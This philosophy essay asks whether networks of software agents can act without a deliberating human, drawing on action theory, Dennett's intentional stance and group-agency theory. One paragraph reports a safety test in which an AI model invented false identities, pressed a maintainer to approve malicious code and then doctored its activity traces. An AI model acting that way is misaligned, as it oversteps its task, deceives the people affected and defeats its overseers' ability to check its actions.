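# Does a Network of Automated Agents Need a Deliberating Human in Order to Act?

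## What does it mean to say that a network of agents acts?

To philosophers, an agent is something that pursues goals by responding to its circumstances, though they differ on what else agency requires. A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose behaviour depends on one another's. The agents may be human, artificial or a mix. Companies and football teams are examples, and so are groups of computer programs that pass work to each other. People have long disputed whether systems such as companies and states can themselves act, and whether they need a reasoning person in charge to do so. The same questions now arise for software.

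A hypothetical chain of hardware shops buys its stock through three software agents. One forecasts demand, one negotiates with suppliers and one pays. One night the forecasting agent raises its estimate for dehumidifiers, based on recent sales and a report of wet weather. The negotiating agent asks four suppliers for prices and agrees to buy 400 machines from one of them. The paying agent finds that the sum is within the monthly budget and sends the deposit. By morning the supplier's staff are loading a lorry. No person at the chain chose the product, the quantity or the supplier, though a director approved the system last year, an engineer wrote the agents' instructions, and someone in finance entered the budget.

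If the network ordered the dehumidifiers, we can ask for its reason, but if the order merely came about, we can ask only what caused it, as we would with a flooded cellar. Perhaps the chain placed the order, as an organised group with goals of its own, or perhaps the people and the software placed it together, with neither doing so alone.

### Action and event

When a fire burns a log, the fire is active and the log passive in a thin sense. Ants building a nest act in a stronger sense. According to a tradition that goes back to Plato and Aristotle, a person knitting a sweater acts in a stronger sense still, because knitting exercises her capacity to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* begins with these grades of activity, and most of the philosophy of action concerns the last. Ludwig Wittgenstein posed the problem using a single movement. An arm may go up because its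 owner raises it or because someone tickles him in his sleep, and the problem is to say what the first case has that the second lacks. The same question applies to the deposit, since the same sum might have left the same account because a corrupted record set off a transfer.

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) used the example of spilled coffee to distinguish a person's actions from other events. A man may spill his coffee on purpose. He may also empty the cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea, and so spill the coffee unintentionally, but the spilling is still his action. If somebody jiggles his hand, the spilling is not his action, although it is still correct to say that he spilled the coffee. He is doing something intentionally in the first two cases but not in the third. Davidson therefore proposed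 that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what he did was intentional under some description.

Mistakes count as actions by this criterion. If an officer torpedoes and sinks the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, sinking the *Bismarck* is still his action, because it is the same act as his intentional attempt to sink the *Tirpitz*, described differently. Suppose the negotiating agent had misread a unit and bought 400 pallets of dehumidifiers. If the network was intentionally doing something, such as restocking the shops, it made a mistake. Otherwise it only malfunctioned, and buying the pallets was not its action, just as spilling coffee is not your action when someone jiggles your hand.

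By this criterion, the director may have acted too. In another of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Alerting the prowler is something he did, even though he never had that description of his act in mind. Joel Feinberg, another philosopher of action, called this the accordion effect, because an act can be described so that it includes more or fewer of its consequences. The director may likewise have ordered 400 dehumidifiers without knowing it, by signing a form a year ago. It is not obvious how far this effect extends when several other agents, each responding to its own circumstances, come between the signature and the lorry.

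### The standard account: belief, desire and intention

All of this depends on what "intentional" means. Davidson explained it through the agent's reasons. Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and believes that this action is of that kind. Davidson called this attitude and belief together the primary reason for the action, and argued that they also cause it.

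The argument for the causal part depends on what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He also wants a cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair of desire and belief would make sense of the trip, but he may have gone only for the haircut. If both pairs justify the trip equally well, justification cannot distinguish the reason he acted on from the reason he merely had. Davidson's answer was that the reason Larry acted on is the one that caused the trip. Philosophers who reject causal accounts need another way to distinguish the two, and some of them appeal to what Larry would have done if Gus had stopped cutting hair.

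Later work added intention as a mental state separate from belief and desire. Michael Bratman pointed out that a person can want clean teeth, and believe that this takes a visit to the dentist, for months without taking any step towards going. An intention settles whether to go, which a desire only influences. The usual formula is then that a piece of behaviour is an intentional action if and only if the right mental states (beliefs, desires, intentions) cause it in the right way.

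The last four words are needed because a belief and a desire can cause the very movement they give someone reason to make without that movement being intentional. Suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. One popular repair is to require that the mental state go on guiding the behaviour while it happens. The climber's case fails this requirement, because his hands would not have adjusted if the rope had turned out to be sticky. We can at least look for such guidance in a purchasing network, for example by checking whether it would have cut the order if the weather report had turned dry at midnight.

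The formula mentions neither human beings nor deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the theory requires only that an agent have the right functional organisation, meaning states that would cause the right behaviour in the right way. Davidson thought that one could always set out an agent's reason as the premises of a small argument, but he took that argument to be part of the analysis of what a reason is, not a train of thought that the agent must have gone through. He also held that only humans have the relevant attitudes, because he thought that having them requires command of a language. That condition rules out cats, but it is less clear whether it rules out software that negotiates in English.

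Networks raise a further difficulty because the parts of a reason can be in different agents. In the purchasing case, the nearest thing to a belief, that rain is coming and dehumidifiers will sell, is in the forecasting agent. The nearest thing to a desire, for full shelves at a low price, is in the negotiating agent's instructions, and the agent that pays holds the budget. A belief and a desire make up a reason only if the same agent has both. Here that is true only if the network is one agent, which is what the argument had to show.

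### Dennett's proposal: prediction first

Daniel Dennett, also an American philosopher, started from how an observer predicts a system's behaviour. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered a person playing chess against a computer. She could in principle predict its moves by tracing the energies through the machine (the physical stance), or by working through its program on the assumption that every part does its job (the design stance). Against a good program, neither method works in practice. Her best chance is to ask which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess and the information the machine has. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour one can predict and explain by taking it.

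*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) explains how to predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. We first decide to treat it that way, then work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. We predict that it will do whatever furthers those wants in light of those beliefs. This method gives usable predictions for the hardware chain. The network ought to believe that rain is coming and ought to want stocked shops at low cost, so we predict that it will buy dehumidifiers and drop a supplier who raises his price.

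One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything. It correctly predicts that a lectern will stay put if we assume that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replied that the stance gives no predictive power in this case, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. He credited a harder objection to Robert Nozick. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would have no use for beliefs and desires, so perhaps these exist only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett answered that there are indefinitely many ways to order 500 shares of General Motors, with different fingers on different telephones, and nearly all of them have the same effect on the market. Martians who saw only particles would miss that pattern,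 and the pattern is real. Whether the stance succeeds is therefore a matter of fact, even though we can choose whether to take it.

*True Believers* also describes a machine that resembles the purchasing network. An ordinary thermostat is a poor candidate for beliefs about heat, since the same mechanism, wired differently, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagined gradually adding to it. He gave it an eye that can recognize shivering occupants, some facts about geography, and the ability to choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do, until practically the only one left is heating a particular room. At that point, he thought, it has beliefs about heat and about the room.

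How much this proves depends on whether one follows Dennett's earlier or later view. In 1971 he said only that ascribing beliefs to the chess computer works, and set aside whether it really has them. By 1981 he held that to have beliefs is just to be reliably predictable in this way. Most defenders of the standard account disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are mostly realists, who think it right to ascribe a belief only where the agent has an inner state with the right content. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, complained that a strict notion of agency excludes all artificial systems and a loose one includes them all, so neither distinguishes a humanoid robot from diagnostic software. He proposed a scale of agency with several grades.

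Dennett explicitly said that one can treat a machine as an intentional system whether or not it is conscious or has moral standing, so a network might qualify even if one could not blame it for anything. The intentional stance might also work for each of the three purchasing agents but add nothing when applied to the three together.

### What language-model agents do

The software in the example is fairly ordinary. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would seem to include the thermostat. More recent definitions concern agents built on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers add code to such a model for memory, reasoning and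 tool use. The resulting agent can plan a task over many steps, search for information or operate other programs, and delegate parts of the work to other agents.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish these systems by their autonomy, the capacity to act without external direction or control. Their definition does not require humanlike mental states. This direction usually comes from a person, but they allow that it may come from another AI system. That complicates the purchasing case, because the paying agent may do only what the negotiating agent's invoice calls for, and so have very little autonomy, even though no human directs either agent.

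Agents of this kind also take steps that nobody listed for them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5, while pursuing an assigned goal, invented several false identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered the traces of its earlier activity so that they looked harmless.

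When several agents are involved, we also have to ask whether their separate actions amount to a single action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) gives the example of someone who has met with a lot of rudeness lately and may wonder whether it is a coincidence or a concerted effort. The purchasing agents' actions are not related by coincidence, since each agent works on what the last one hands over. But dependence alone does not show that they act as one, because drivers in a traffic jam also depend on one another, and nobody thinks the jam has a goal.

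### Three claims about the human

Someone who says such a system needs a human may mean any of three things. The constitutive claim is that a system acts only if a deliberating human is part of it and directs it. The responsibility claim is that some human must be answerable for what the system does. The oversight claim is that human supervision makes the system's conduct safer or more legitimate. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false, but they are easy to confuse, partly because, as Davidson observed, when we say who did something we are typically accusing someone or assigning responsibility.

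If the constitutive claim is true, the dehumidifier order was not an action, because nobody directed it. It does not follow that anyone must answer for the order, or that supervision would help. The chain and its suppliers might have fairly agreed that a common fund covers losses from unwanted orders and that no person is to blame. The chain might also have tried supervision and found that its buyers, reviewing the night's orders at six in the morning, struck out good orders as often as bad ones.

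Suppose instead that the network can act with no one directing it, but the buyers are still hopeless. The responsibility claim may still hold, if fairness demands that whoever sets up such a system and profits from it answers for what it buys. The law already deals with some of these questions without a theory of action. Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency, and notes that the actions of something that falls well short of moral agency can still have legal consequences. A corporation, for example, can sign contracts and be sued, although philosophers still disagree about whether it is a moral agent.

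In the case that illustrates the oversight claim, the common fund is back, the network can still act, and one buyer who is good at the job replaces the previous buyers. She notices the 400 pallets before the money is spent. Her presence makes purchasing safer, but the network would have acted without her, and no one, including her, has to answer for what she misses.

### Where the human stands

The claims also require different things of the person, so her place in the arrangement matters. She may direct the whole network, like a buyer who decides that the shops need 400 dehumidifiers and has the three agents get them. She may be one member of it. If a human negotiator replaced the software one, she would receive a figure, haggle, and pass on a price. She would reason throughout, but the order as a whole would be no more her decision than it was the program's. Or she may be outside the network,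 like the engineer who wrote the instructions beforehand or a supervisor who watches the orders.

Engineers and regulators more often speak of loops. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given step until a person approves it, so the deposit waits for a click. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so the deposit leaves at six unless somebody stops it. Both terms describe what the system may do without a person's consent, not whether that person directs anything. A buyer who sets the goal on Monday and then goes on holiday has directed the whole process from outside any loop. A clerk who approves forty payments before breakfast is in the loop for each one. There is no order without his click, but whether he decided on the order depends on what, if anything, he considered before clicking.

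## Why might action require a human who deliberates?

Suppose the clerk who approves forty payments before breakfast considers none of them, and the software that prepared them cannot consider anything. Perhaps, then, nobody decided on the orders. Someone who holds the constitutive claim would go further and say that nobody acted, however much money left the account. The best argument for this view has four premises and a conclusion:

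1. To act is to do something for a reason.
2. Only a being that can weigh reasons does anything for a reason.
3. In a network of people and software, only the people can weigh reasons. The software pursues goals that its makers and users gave it.
4. A network does something for a person's reason only if that person directs the network.
5. So a network acts only if a deliberating human is part of it and directs it.

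The conclusion follows only if a network cannot weigh reasons unless at least one of its members weighs them. Philosophers who believe in group agents dispute this, but we can grant it for now. Premise 1 is roughly the standard account of intentional action. The other three premises need more defence.

### Weighing reasons

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law. A cup that rolls off a table obeys the law of gravity without any idea of gravity. A woman who repays a loan because she thinks people should keep their promises acts on her own idea of what people should do, an idea she could have rejected. She may want to keep the money, but she can notice this desire and ask whether it gives her a good reason to do so. Christine Korsgaard, a present-day Kantian, considers this ability to step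 back from a desire central to human agency.

Nothing in the hardware chain's software seems to step back in this way. The negotiating agent looks for a low price because it was instructed to. A human buyer with the same instructions might wonder whether the cheapest supplier kept his prices low by underpaying his staff, and decide that the saving was not worth it.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an act is intentional if we can ask "Why?" about it, meaning "For what reason?" Suppose a man knocks a cup off a table. If he says he jumped because he thought he saw a face at the window, he has given a cause and not a reason, so he did not do it intentionally. If he did not know that he had knocked the cup off, he has no reason to give. A buyer could tell us why she ordered 400 dehumidifiers, but defenders of premise 2 doubt that the paying agent could do the same.

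Davidson's requirement that an agent have a language is demanding. Tomczyk (2024) explains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that Davidson thought an agent must have the concepts of truth and falsity, because without them she could not take any attitude towards a thought. He also thought that anyone who thinks must exchange meanings with other people. But an agent who meets this standard need not weigh her reasons each time she acts, as long as she could use them to justify what she did if she were aware of them.

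Davidson needed this concession, because otherwise a driver who brakes for a dog without thinking would not have acted. But it makes the constitutive claim less interesting. If action requires only the ability to deliberate, the clerk acts every time he clicks, even if he is thinking about something else, and his presence adds no thought to the orders. If action requires actual deliberation, most of what people do is not action. A defender could require deliberation only at the important points, but would then need a reason other than the nature of action for choosing those points.

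Kant's argument also extends beyond humans. He held that the moral law applies to every rational being, and as a young man he speculated about the inhabitants of other planets. To show that the deliberator must be human, one has to show that nothing else in the network can deliberate.

### Cats and bacteria

A cat crouches behind a flowerpot, waits for a blackbird to turn its back, and creeps forward. It would be odd to deny that the cat is acting to catch the bird, even though it presumably hasn't considered leaving the bird alone. Anscombe attributed intentions to animals, but Davidson did not.

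Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, proposed three conditions for agency that they thought were jointly sufficient. An agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, it must be an active source of its interactions with them, and it must regulate those interactions by its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three, because it makes and maintains its own membrane, drives its own movement, and needs the food to survive. A cell undergoing passive osmosis does not qualify, even if the osmosis benefits it, because the cell is not driving the process. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of his tremors, but they are not his actions, because he does not regulate them by any norm of his own.

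It is surprisingly hard to say what makes something an active source. Gravity does nearly all the work both for a diver and for a man who falls off a cliff, and measurements of the two descents would hardly differ. Barandiaran and colleagues located the difference in what happens before the drop. In slightly simplified notation, with S for the state of the agent and E for the state of its environment, they wrote:

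dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during an interval T, where p belongs to Q

Q is the set of conditions under which agent and environment affect each other, such as having solid ground underfoot. Agent and environment have the same role in the first two equations, since each changes in a way that depends on both. The third equation is asymmetric because, for some period, the agent's own state changes one of the conditions, p. The diver does this when she pushes off, after which gravity can move her. A bird gliding on the wind is acting for the same reason, although the wind supplies most of the energy.

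None of this requires reasoning. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) has since traced agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, up to human autonomy. If this account is right, either some things act for reasons they cannot weigh, or some kinds of action do not involve reasons at all. The argument for the constitutive claim fails in both cases, unless its defenders mean a narrower kind of action.

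The case for requiring a deliberating human usually rests on a distinction between acting and acting for reasons that one can answer for. A bacterium swims to feed, but nobody can argue with it. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) uses "responsible agency" to mean pursuing goals within rules while also being able to understand criticism and to defend or change what one is doing. A small child who crosses the room for a toy, keeping to her parents' rules, does not have this ability yet. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) similarly distinguishes a mechanistic view, on which an agent is anything that can act on information, from a volitional view, on which an agent makes decisions according to its own desires. She thinks that AI may be an agent on the mechanistic view but cannot be one on the volitional view.

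This is a good reply, but it narrows the conclusion to the claim that only answerable action needs a deliberating being. A network without one might still act as the cat does. It could pursue a goal, adjust to a supplier's counter-offer, and make mistakes. The reply also brings the constitutive claim closer to the responsibility claim, though they remain different. For example, a ten-year-old can explain why she took her brother's bicycle and listen to an argument against taking it, but that doesn't settle who pays for the broken wheel.

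### Borrowed goals

Bacteria do little to help show that software acts, because Barandiaran and colleagues insist that an agent's norms must be its own. They thought people usually call a robot an agent only because its parts hold together and it does well by the standards of its designer or an observer. They quoted the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact's identity depends on the people who recognise it, while an organism's identity is its own. A bacterium that fails to feed itself dies, but if the negotiating agent overpays for dehumidifiers, the loss falls on the chain rather than the agent.

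Longin disagreed, arguing that AI systems easily meet the requirement for norms because people program them to minimise errors or maximise a reward. This argument is weak because Barandiaran and colleagues excluded norms that a programmer chose. Their definition does not rule out machines, though, since it covers anything, living or not, that is organised so that it helps to sustain itself by regulating its interactions with its surroundings.

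The American philosopher John Searle made a related point about the mind by comparing three remarks: that he is thirsty, that his lawn is thirsty, and that a certain French sentence means "I am thirsty". When Searle is thirsty he really wants a drink, whereas the lawn only behaves as if it wanted one. The French sentence is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way. On Searle's view, the words "buy at the lowest price" in the negotiating agent's instructions get their meaning from people, and the agent merely behaves as if it wanted a bargain.

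Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, developed the most detailed version of the argument. She used a traditional account in which an action open to moral judgement starts with mental states, which must include an "intending to act". These states cause outward behaviour, which affects someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson thought that computers meet all these conditions except the one about mental states. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs about Mary and the same desire to stop her from doing something reprehensible. Both see a gun, but only John picks it up and fires. Johnson explained the difference by John's intending to act, which she traced to his freedom.

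She argued that computers have only the purposes people build into them. Designers build a machine to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and users set it going. She illustrated this with a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded, so it would be a mistake to regard the mine as we would a falling rock. She applied the same reasoning to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants worms in them, and learns to do this in ways that its designer and user do not fully understand. In her view, the program is part of an action and acts together with its designer and user.

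One objection is that people also get their goals from others. A woman may become a vet because her father wanted her to. If she still gets up at four in the morning to deliver calves thirty years later, after he has died, the goal is plainly hers. Perhaps it is hers because she has thought about it and would choose it again, because it fits with other things she cares about, or because she minds when she fails. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly accept that an individual can take over norms from society, provided that the individual itself acts on them and succeeds or fails by them. They also suggest that success or failure should affect the individual.

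We should therefore ask what a goal now does in a system, because its origin does not settle whose goal it is. The purchasing agents have a weak claim to their goals on this test. If an engineer changed a sentence in the negotiating agent's instructions to ask for fast delivery instead of low prices, the agent would pursue fast delivery, and nothing in it would still favor low prices. A defender of the borrowed-goals argument might add that the vet, unlike the software, could have thought about her father's plan and rejected it. That may be true, but then her ability to deliberate makes the difference, and the point about borrowing adds nothing to premise 2.

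Johnson's appeal to freedom has a different problem. She considered neural networks whose behaviour their programmers cannot predict, and replied that we cannot know whether this unpredictability is like human freedom in the way that matters morally. If we cannot know this, we should be unsure whether computers can be independent moral agents, so Johnson's conclusion that they never can be does not follow.

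In the same year, Sullins (2006) argued in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* that a robot could be a moral agent without being a person. Among other things, the robot would have to be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, and it would have to behave in ways we could explain only by ascribing to it a predisposition or intention to do good or harm. For Johnson, no amount of independence in operation is enough, because people built the machine and put it to use for their own purposes.

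If Johnson is right about this, the dehumidifier order was part of a human action, because people set the system up for the chain's purposes, even though nobody decided to buy dehumidifiers. Her account requires humans at the beginning, but they may know nothing of what the machine does later. It therefore doesn't support the idea that a network acts only when a person is directing it.

### Can software weigh reasons?

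Much of the case for a specifically human deliberator depends on the claim in premise 3 that software cannot weigh reasons. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, hold that deliberation is a process in which considerations for and against an action affect what one does. On their view, a machine could in principle go through such a process, just as a brain can.

Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that we cannot simply dismiss the idea that language models already think. Because developers train a model to predict the next piece of text, critics have concluded that it merely parrots what people write. Sekatskaya replies that they confuse the task with how the model performs it. The most efficient way to predict text may be to build an internal model of how the world works, and in her view a system that did this would be thinking.

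Sekatskaya's evidence comes from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models. She describes 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found that Claude models handle routine matters such as syntax locally but pass complex problems with many steps through a shared internal workspace. The contents of this workspace affect the answer before the model begins to produce it. Sekatskaya takes this to be analogous to human deliberation, though she grants that researchers don't yet know how far the similarity goes. The finding is good evidence that the models take intermediate steps but weaker evidence that they weigh reasons, because one can work through a long problem without asking whether to solve it.

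Sekatskaya also argues that current models are weakly responsive to reasons. In the usual sense, an agent is weakly responsive to reasons if there is at least one possible situation in which it would have a sufficient reason to do something else and would do it for that reason. The negotiating agent would meet this standard if it dropped a supplier because of a notice that the supplier's dehumidifiers had been catching fire. The standard is low, since a buyer who responded to fires but ignored fraud, sanctions and a flooded warehouse would also meet it. Sekatskaya calls current reasoning models "emergent agents" and reserves free intentional action for future models with more continuity over time and a stable personality.

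*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) defends the opposite view about abduction, which is reasoning to the best explanation of the facts. It argues that a model's answers may look like abduction because its training text is full of people explaining things, and the statistical traces of cause and effect in that text are often enough to imitate causal reasoning. The paper concedes that these imitations become harder to distinguish from human explanations as models improve, and that new approaches could make its analysis out of date. Sekatskaya's point about training also applies here, since knowing that a model completes text doesn't tell us how it does so.

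A model's words might also be about something without the model meaning anything by them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's argument, which borrows a theory of language from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, that a model's words refer to things because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper replies that the model may not be using the mapping intentionally, and it finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. The invoice that the negotiating agent passes on may therefore be about dehumidifiers even if nothing in the network has ever thought about them.

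If we ask the forecasting agent Anscombe's question, why it raised its estimate, it will readily mention the wet weather. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats a model's reports about itself as weak evidence. The agent may have given a good reason that had nothing to do with the estimate, just as Larry might say that he went to the barber for a cream soda when he really went for the haircut. A better test would be to change the weather report and see whether the estimate changes. The textbook also notes that there is little evidence about how memory, tools and the ability to act affect a model's cognitive status. This matters for the hardware chain, whose agents are language models with exactly these additions.

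Today's software may therefore be unable to weigh reasons, but nobody has shown that software always will be. None of the features that philosophers have proposed as what software lacks clearly belongs to humans alone. Bacteria are alive, software now uses language in some sense, and Johnson herself says we cannot tell whether a machine has the relevant kind of freedom. It would be safer to drop the word "human" and say that action, or at least answerable action, requires a being that deliberates. On that view, though, a network of deliberating programs could act with no human in it.

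### Does someone have to be in charge?

Even if only people can weigh reasons, the argument needs premise 4 to put a person in charge of the network. Nyholm's account of self-driving cars comes closest to an argument for that premise. A self-driving car pursues a goal while responding to its surroundings and following traffic rules. The person inside, or the engineers who monitor the car and update its software, can stop it or change how it drives. Nyholm calls this supervised and deferential agency.

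Nyholm compares two things a small child might do while her parents watch. She might play with her toys because she feels like it, or rake leaves because a parent told her to and is making sure she does it properly. He thinks that she plays on her own, but that she and her parent rake the leaves together, even if she does most of the work, because the parent set the goal and supervises. He thinks the car is like the child raking leaves, because it does not choose to go to the grocery shop, and designers and lawmakers chose its safety standards. He takes the same view of a military robot whose commanders set its goals and will stop using it if they are unhappy with the results.

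Nyholm says that these machines are fairly sophisticated agents and denies only that they act independently, so he does not hold the constitutive claim. Even that denial is open to doubt. A falconer chooses where to hunt, releases her falcon and can call it back, but the falcon knows nothing of any plan, so it seems more natural to say that she uses it than that they are carrying out a plan together. Either way, the falcon hunts under her supervision, so having a supervisor does not stop something from acting.

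The supervisor doesn't have to be human either. Nyholm's definition requires only an authority that can stop the agent or take over from it. In the hardware chain, a fourth program could set targets for the other three and cancel any order that missed them. Nyholm's supervisors are all people because he wants to know which people are responsible when a machine causes harm, which is a separate question from whether the machine acts.

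His examples also show that there may be no single person directing what happens. A traveller who owns a self-driving car decides where it goes, and the company that keeps updating it determines how it gets there. Nyholm does not try to settle which of them is more responsible. In the hardware chain, the director, the engineer and the person who entered the budget may all have deliberated carefully without any of them deliberating about dehumidifiers.

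We could still say that the director directed the order if arranging the conditions in advance counts as directing. A diver, after all, acts by arranging for gravity to pull her down. But she knows where the water is, and the director had no idea that the network would buy dehumidifiers. If his signature is enough, almost every automated network has a human director, and the constitutive claim rules out very little. If a director must instead make choices while the network is running, a traveller who falls asleep in her self-driving car is not directing it, though it still takes her to the shops.

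Nyholm accepts that people could completely lose control of a robot, which would then no longer be collaborating with them. He thinks there might be nobody to hold responsible for what it did, but he does not suggest that it would stop acting. A defender of the constitutive claim would have to say that the robot had become a mere hazard, like a landslide, even though soldiers trying to escape it would still benefit from working out its goal.

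## Can an organised group act when no member decides for it?

The argument for the constitutive claim relied on the assumption that a network can weigh reasons only if at least one of its members does. But companies, courts and churches often seem to act for reasons even though no single person in them decided what to do. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that some organised bodies are "group agents", which are agents in their own right, with goals and judgements that may differ from those of their members. If they are right, a group can act with nobody directing it, and we can ask whether it would still act if all its members were programs.

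### What makes a group an agent

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent of any kind. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. A firm might meet these conditions if its sales reports record a fall in demand, its business plan sets a profit target, and its managers cut production when the reports come in.

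On List and Pettit's view, the hardware chain's purchasing network could have a reason for its order even though one agent has the belief about rain and another has the desire for full shelves. The network itself can have both if it is organised so that they regularly combine to produce suitable orders.

One suitable order is not enough to make a group an agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, points out that a sunflower reliably follows the sun but isn't an agent, because an agent has to keep pursuing its goals through larger changes in its circumstances. He imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a child in danger in the water. They save her together, but they are not a group agent. Nothing about the group settles what they would have done with a life raft, or on a hike with the child stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what such helpful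 people would think of. A lifeboat crew, however, has standing goals and a way of making new plans, so there is often a fact about what it would do, even after half the crew has retired.

Most crowds are not agents by this standard. List says that ascribing goals to the pedestrians on a street as a group would explain nothing about them. He also denies that workers become a group agent by going on strike, even if they share an intention and all gain from the strike. The trade union that called the strike may well be a group agent, and it can remain one even when its members disagree about its aims.

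Markets are harder to exclude because they respond so well to circumstances. When a drought ruins the wheat, the price rises, people eat less bread, and farmers elsewhere sow more. But the buyers and sellers are each pursuing their own ends, and if the price failed to rise, the market would not try another way to save wheat. The four suppliers who quoted for dehumidifiers are a small market. Their competition may lower the price, but only the negotiating agent is trying to lower it. The three purchasing agents have a better claim to be a group agent, provided they would also buy fans in a heatwave and find a new supplier if the old one went bankrupt.

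### Three checkers and one rule

Even an organised group may seem to have no views beyond those of its members. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people could form a single agent by agreeing to follow the majority on every issue. But this rule can leave the group with judgements that nobody could act on.

Imagine that the chain has three more software agents, A, B and C, which check every change to its purchasing software. Their rule is to release a change only if the tests pass and the change is authorised, and to release it whenever both conditions hold. (Without the second half of the rule, they could consistently accept both conditions and still hold the change back.) B thinks that the director's approval covered only an earlier version. C refuses to count a test that failed and then passed on a second try. They vote as follows:

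| | Did the tests pass? | Is the change authorised? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent has applied the rule correctly to its own findings. Yet most agents accept that the tests passed, most accept that the change is authorised, and most refuse to release it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same problem in courts with several judges, and Pettit later generalised it as the discursive dilemma.

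One way out is to count only the votes on release, in which case the change is not released. But the group could not then tell an engineer which condition the change had failed, because a majority found that it met each one. The other way is to vote on the two conditions and apply the rule to the results. The group then releases the change and can explain why, though it has overruled two of its three members on release. The votes are the same either way, so the procedure determines whether the change goes out, and we cannot identify the group's decision by asking what most members wanted.

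A voted for release, so the group may just have done what A wanted. A third condition, that the engineers can undo the change if it goes wrong, lets us rule this out. Suppose the votes on the three conditions are yes-yes-no from A, yes-no-yes from B and no-yes-yes from C. Every condition passes by two votes to one, but each agent thinks one condition has failed and so opposes release. A group that decides by voting on the conditions will release the change anyway. List notes that in extreme cases no member shares the group's attitude, and this is such a case.

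Other ways of counting votes do not avoid the problem. Shussett, in *Group Agency*, an encyclopedia entry, lists four conditions from List and Pettit's work, at least one of which a group has to relax if it is to stay rational:

- Universal domain: the method works whatever consistent views the members hold.
- Collective rationality: the group's resulting views are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: every member counts equally.
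- Systematicity: the group's view on an issue depends only on the members' views on that issue, and in the same way for every issue.

Deciding by voting on the conditions gives up systematicity, because the group's view on release then depends on votes about other questions. Letting A decide everything would give up anonymity.

Pettit prefers a procedure that leaves more to the members. They vote on each issue in turn and check whether the result is consistent with their earlier votes. If it isn't, they identify the conflicting votes and discuss which to give up. With the original two conditions, A, B and C could restore consistency by releasing the change, or by deciding instead that the tests had failed, that nobody had authorised the change, or both. The votes do not determine which they should choose. Pettit says that the group must therefore make up its own mind, and that if no member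 is willing to give way, it may have to dissolve.

The dilemma removes one reason for denying that groups are agents, namely that their judgements are just their members' judgements, but a group still has to meet the conditions for agency in some other way. As List and Pettit accept, the group's view depends entirely on its members' votes. The same pattern can occur without agents. Three sensors could report on smoke and heat, and a circuit could turn on the sprinklers whenever most of them reported smoke and most of them reported heat. Nobody thinks that such a circuit has a mind of its own, yet it would sometimes turn on the sprinklers when only one sensor had detected both.

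### A voice without a director

Hobbes also described a simpler arrangement where everyone agrees to follow one spokesperson, who sets the group's aims, updates its beliefs and assigns tasks. This arrangement is close to what the constitutive claim requires, since one deliberating human directs everything. But Pettit observes that we could describe such a group as a single powerful individual whom the others help to get what he wants. The more completely one person directs a group, the less reason we have to think the group is also an agent.

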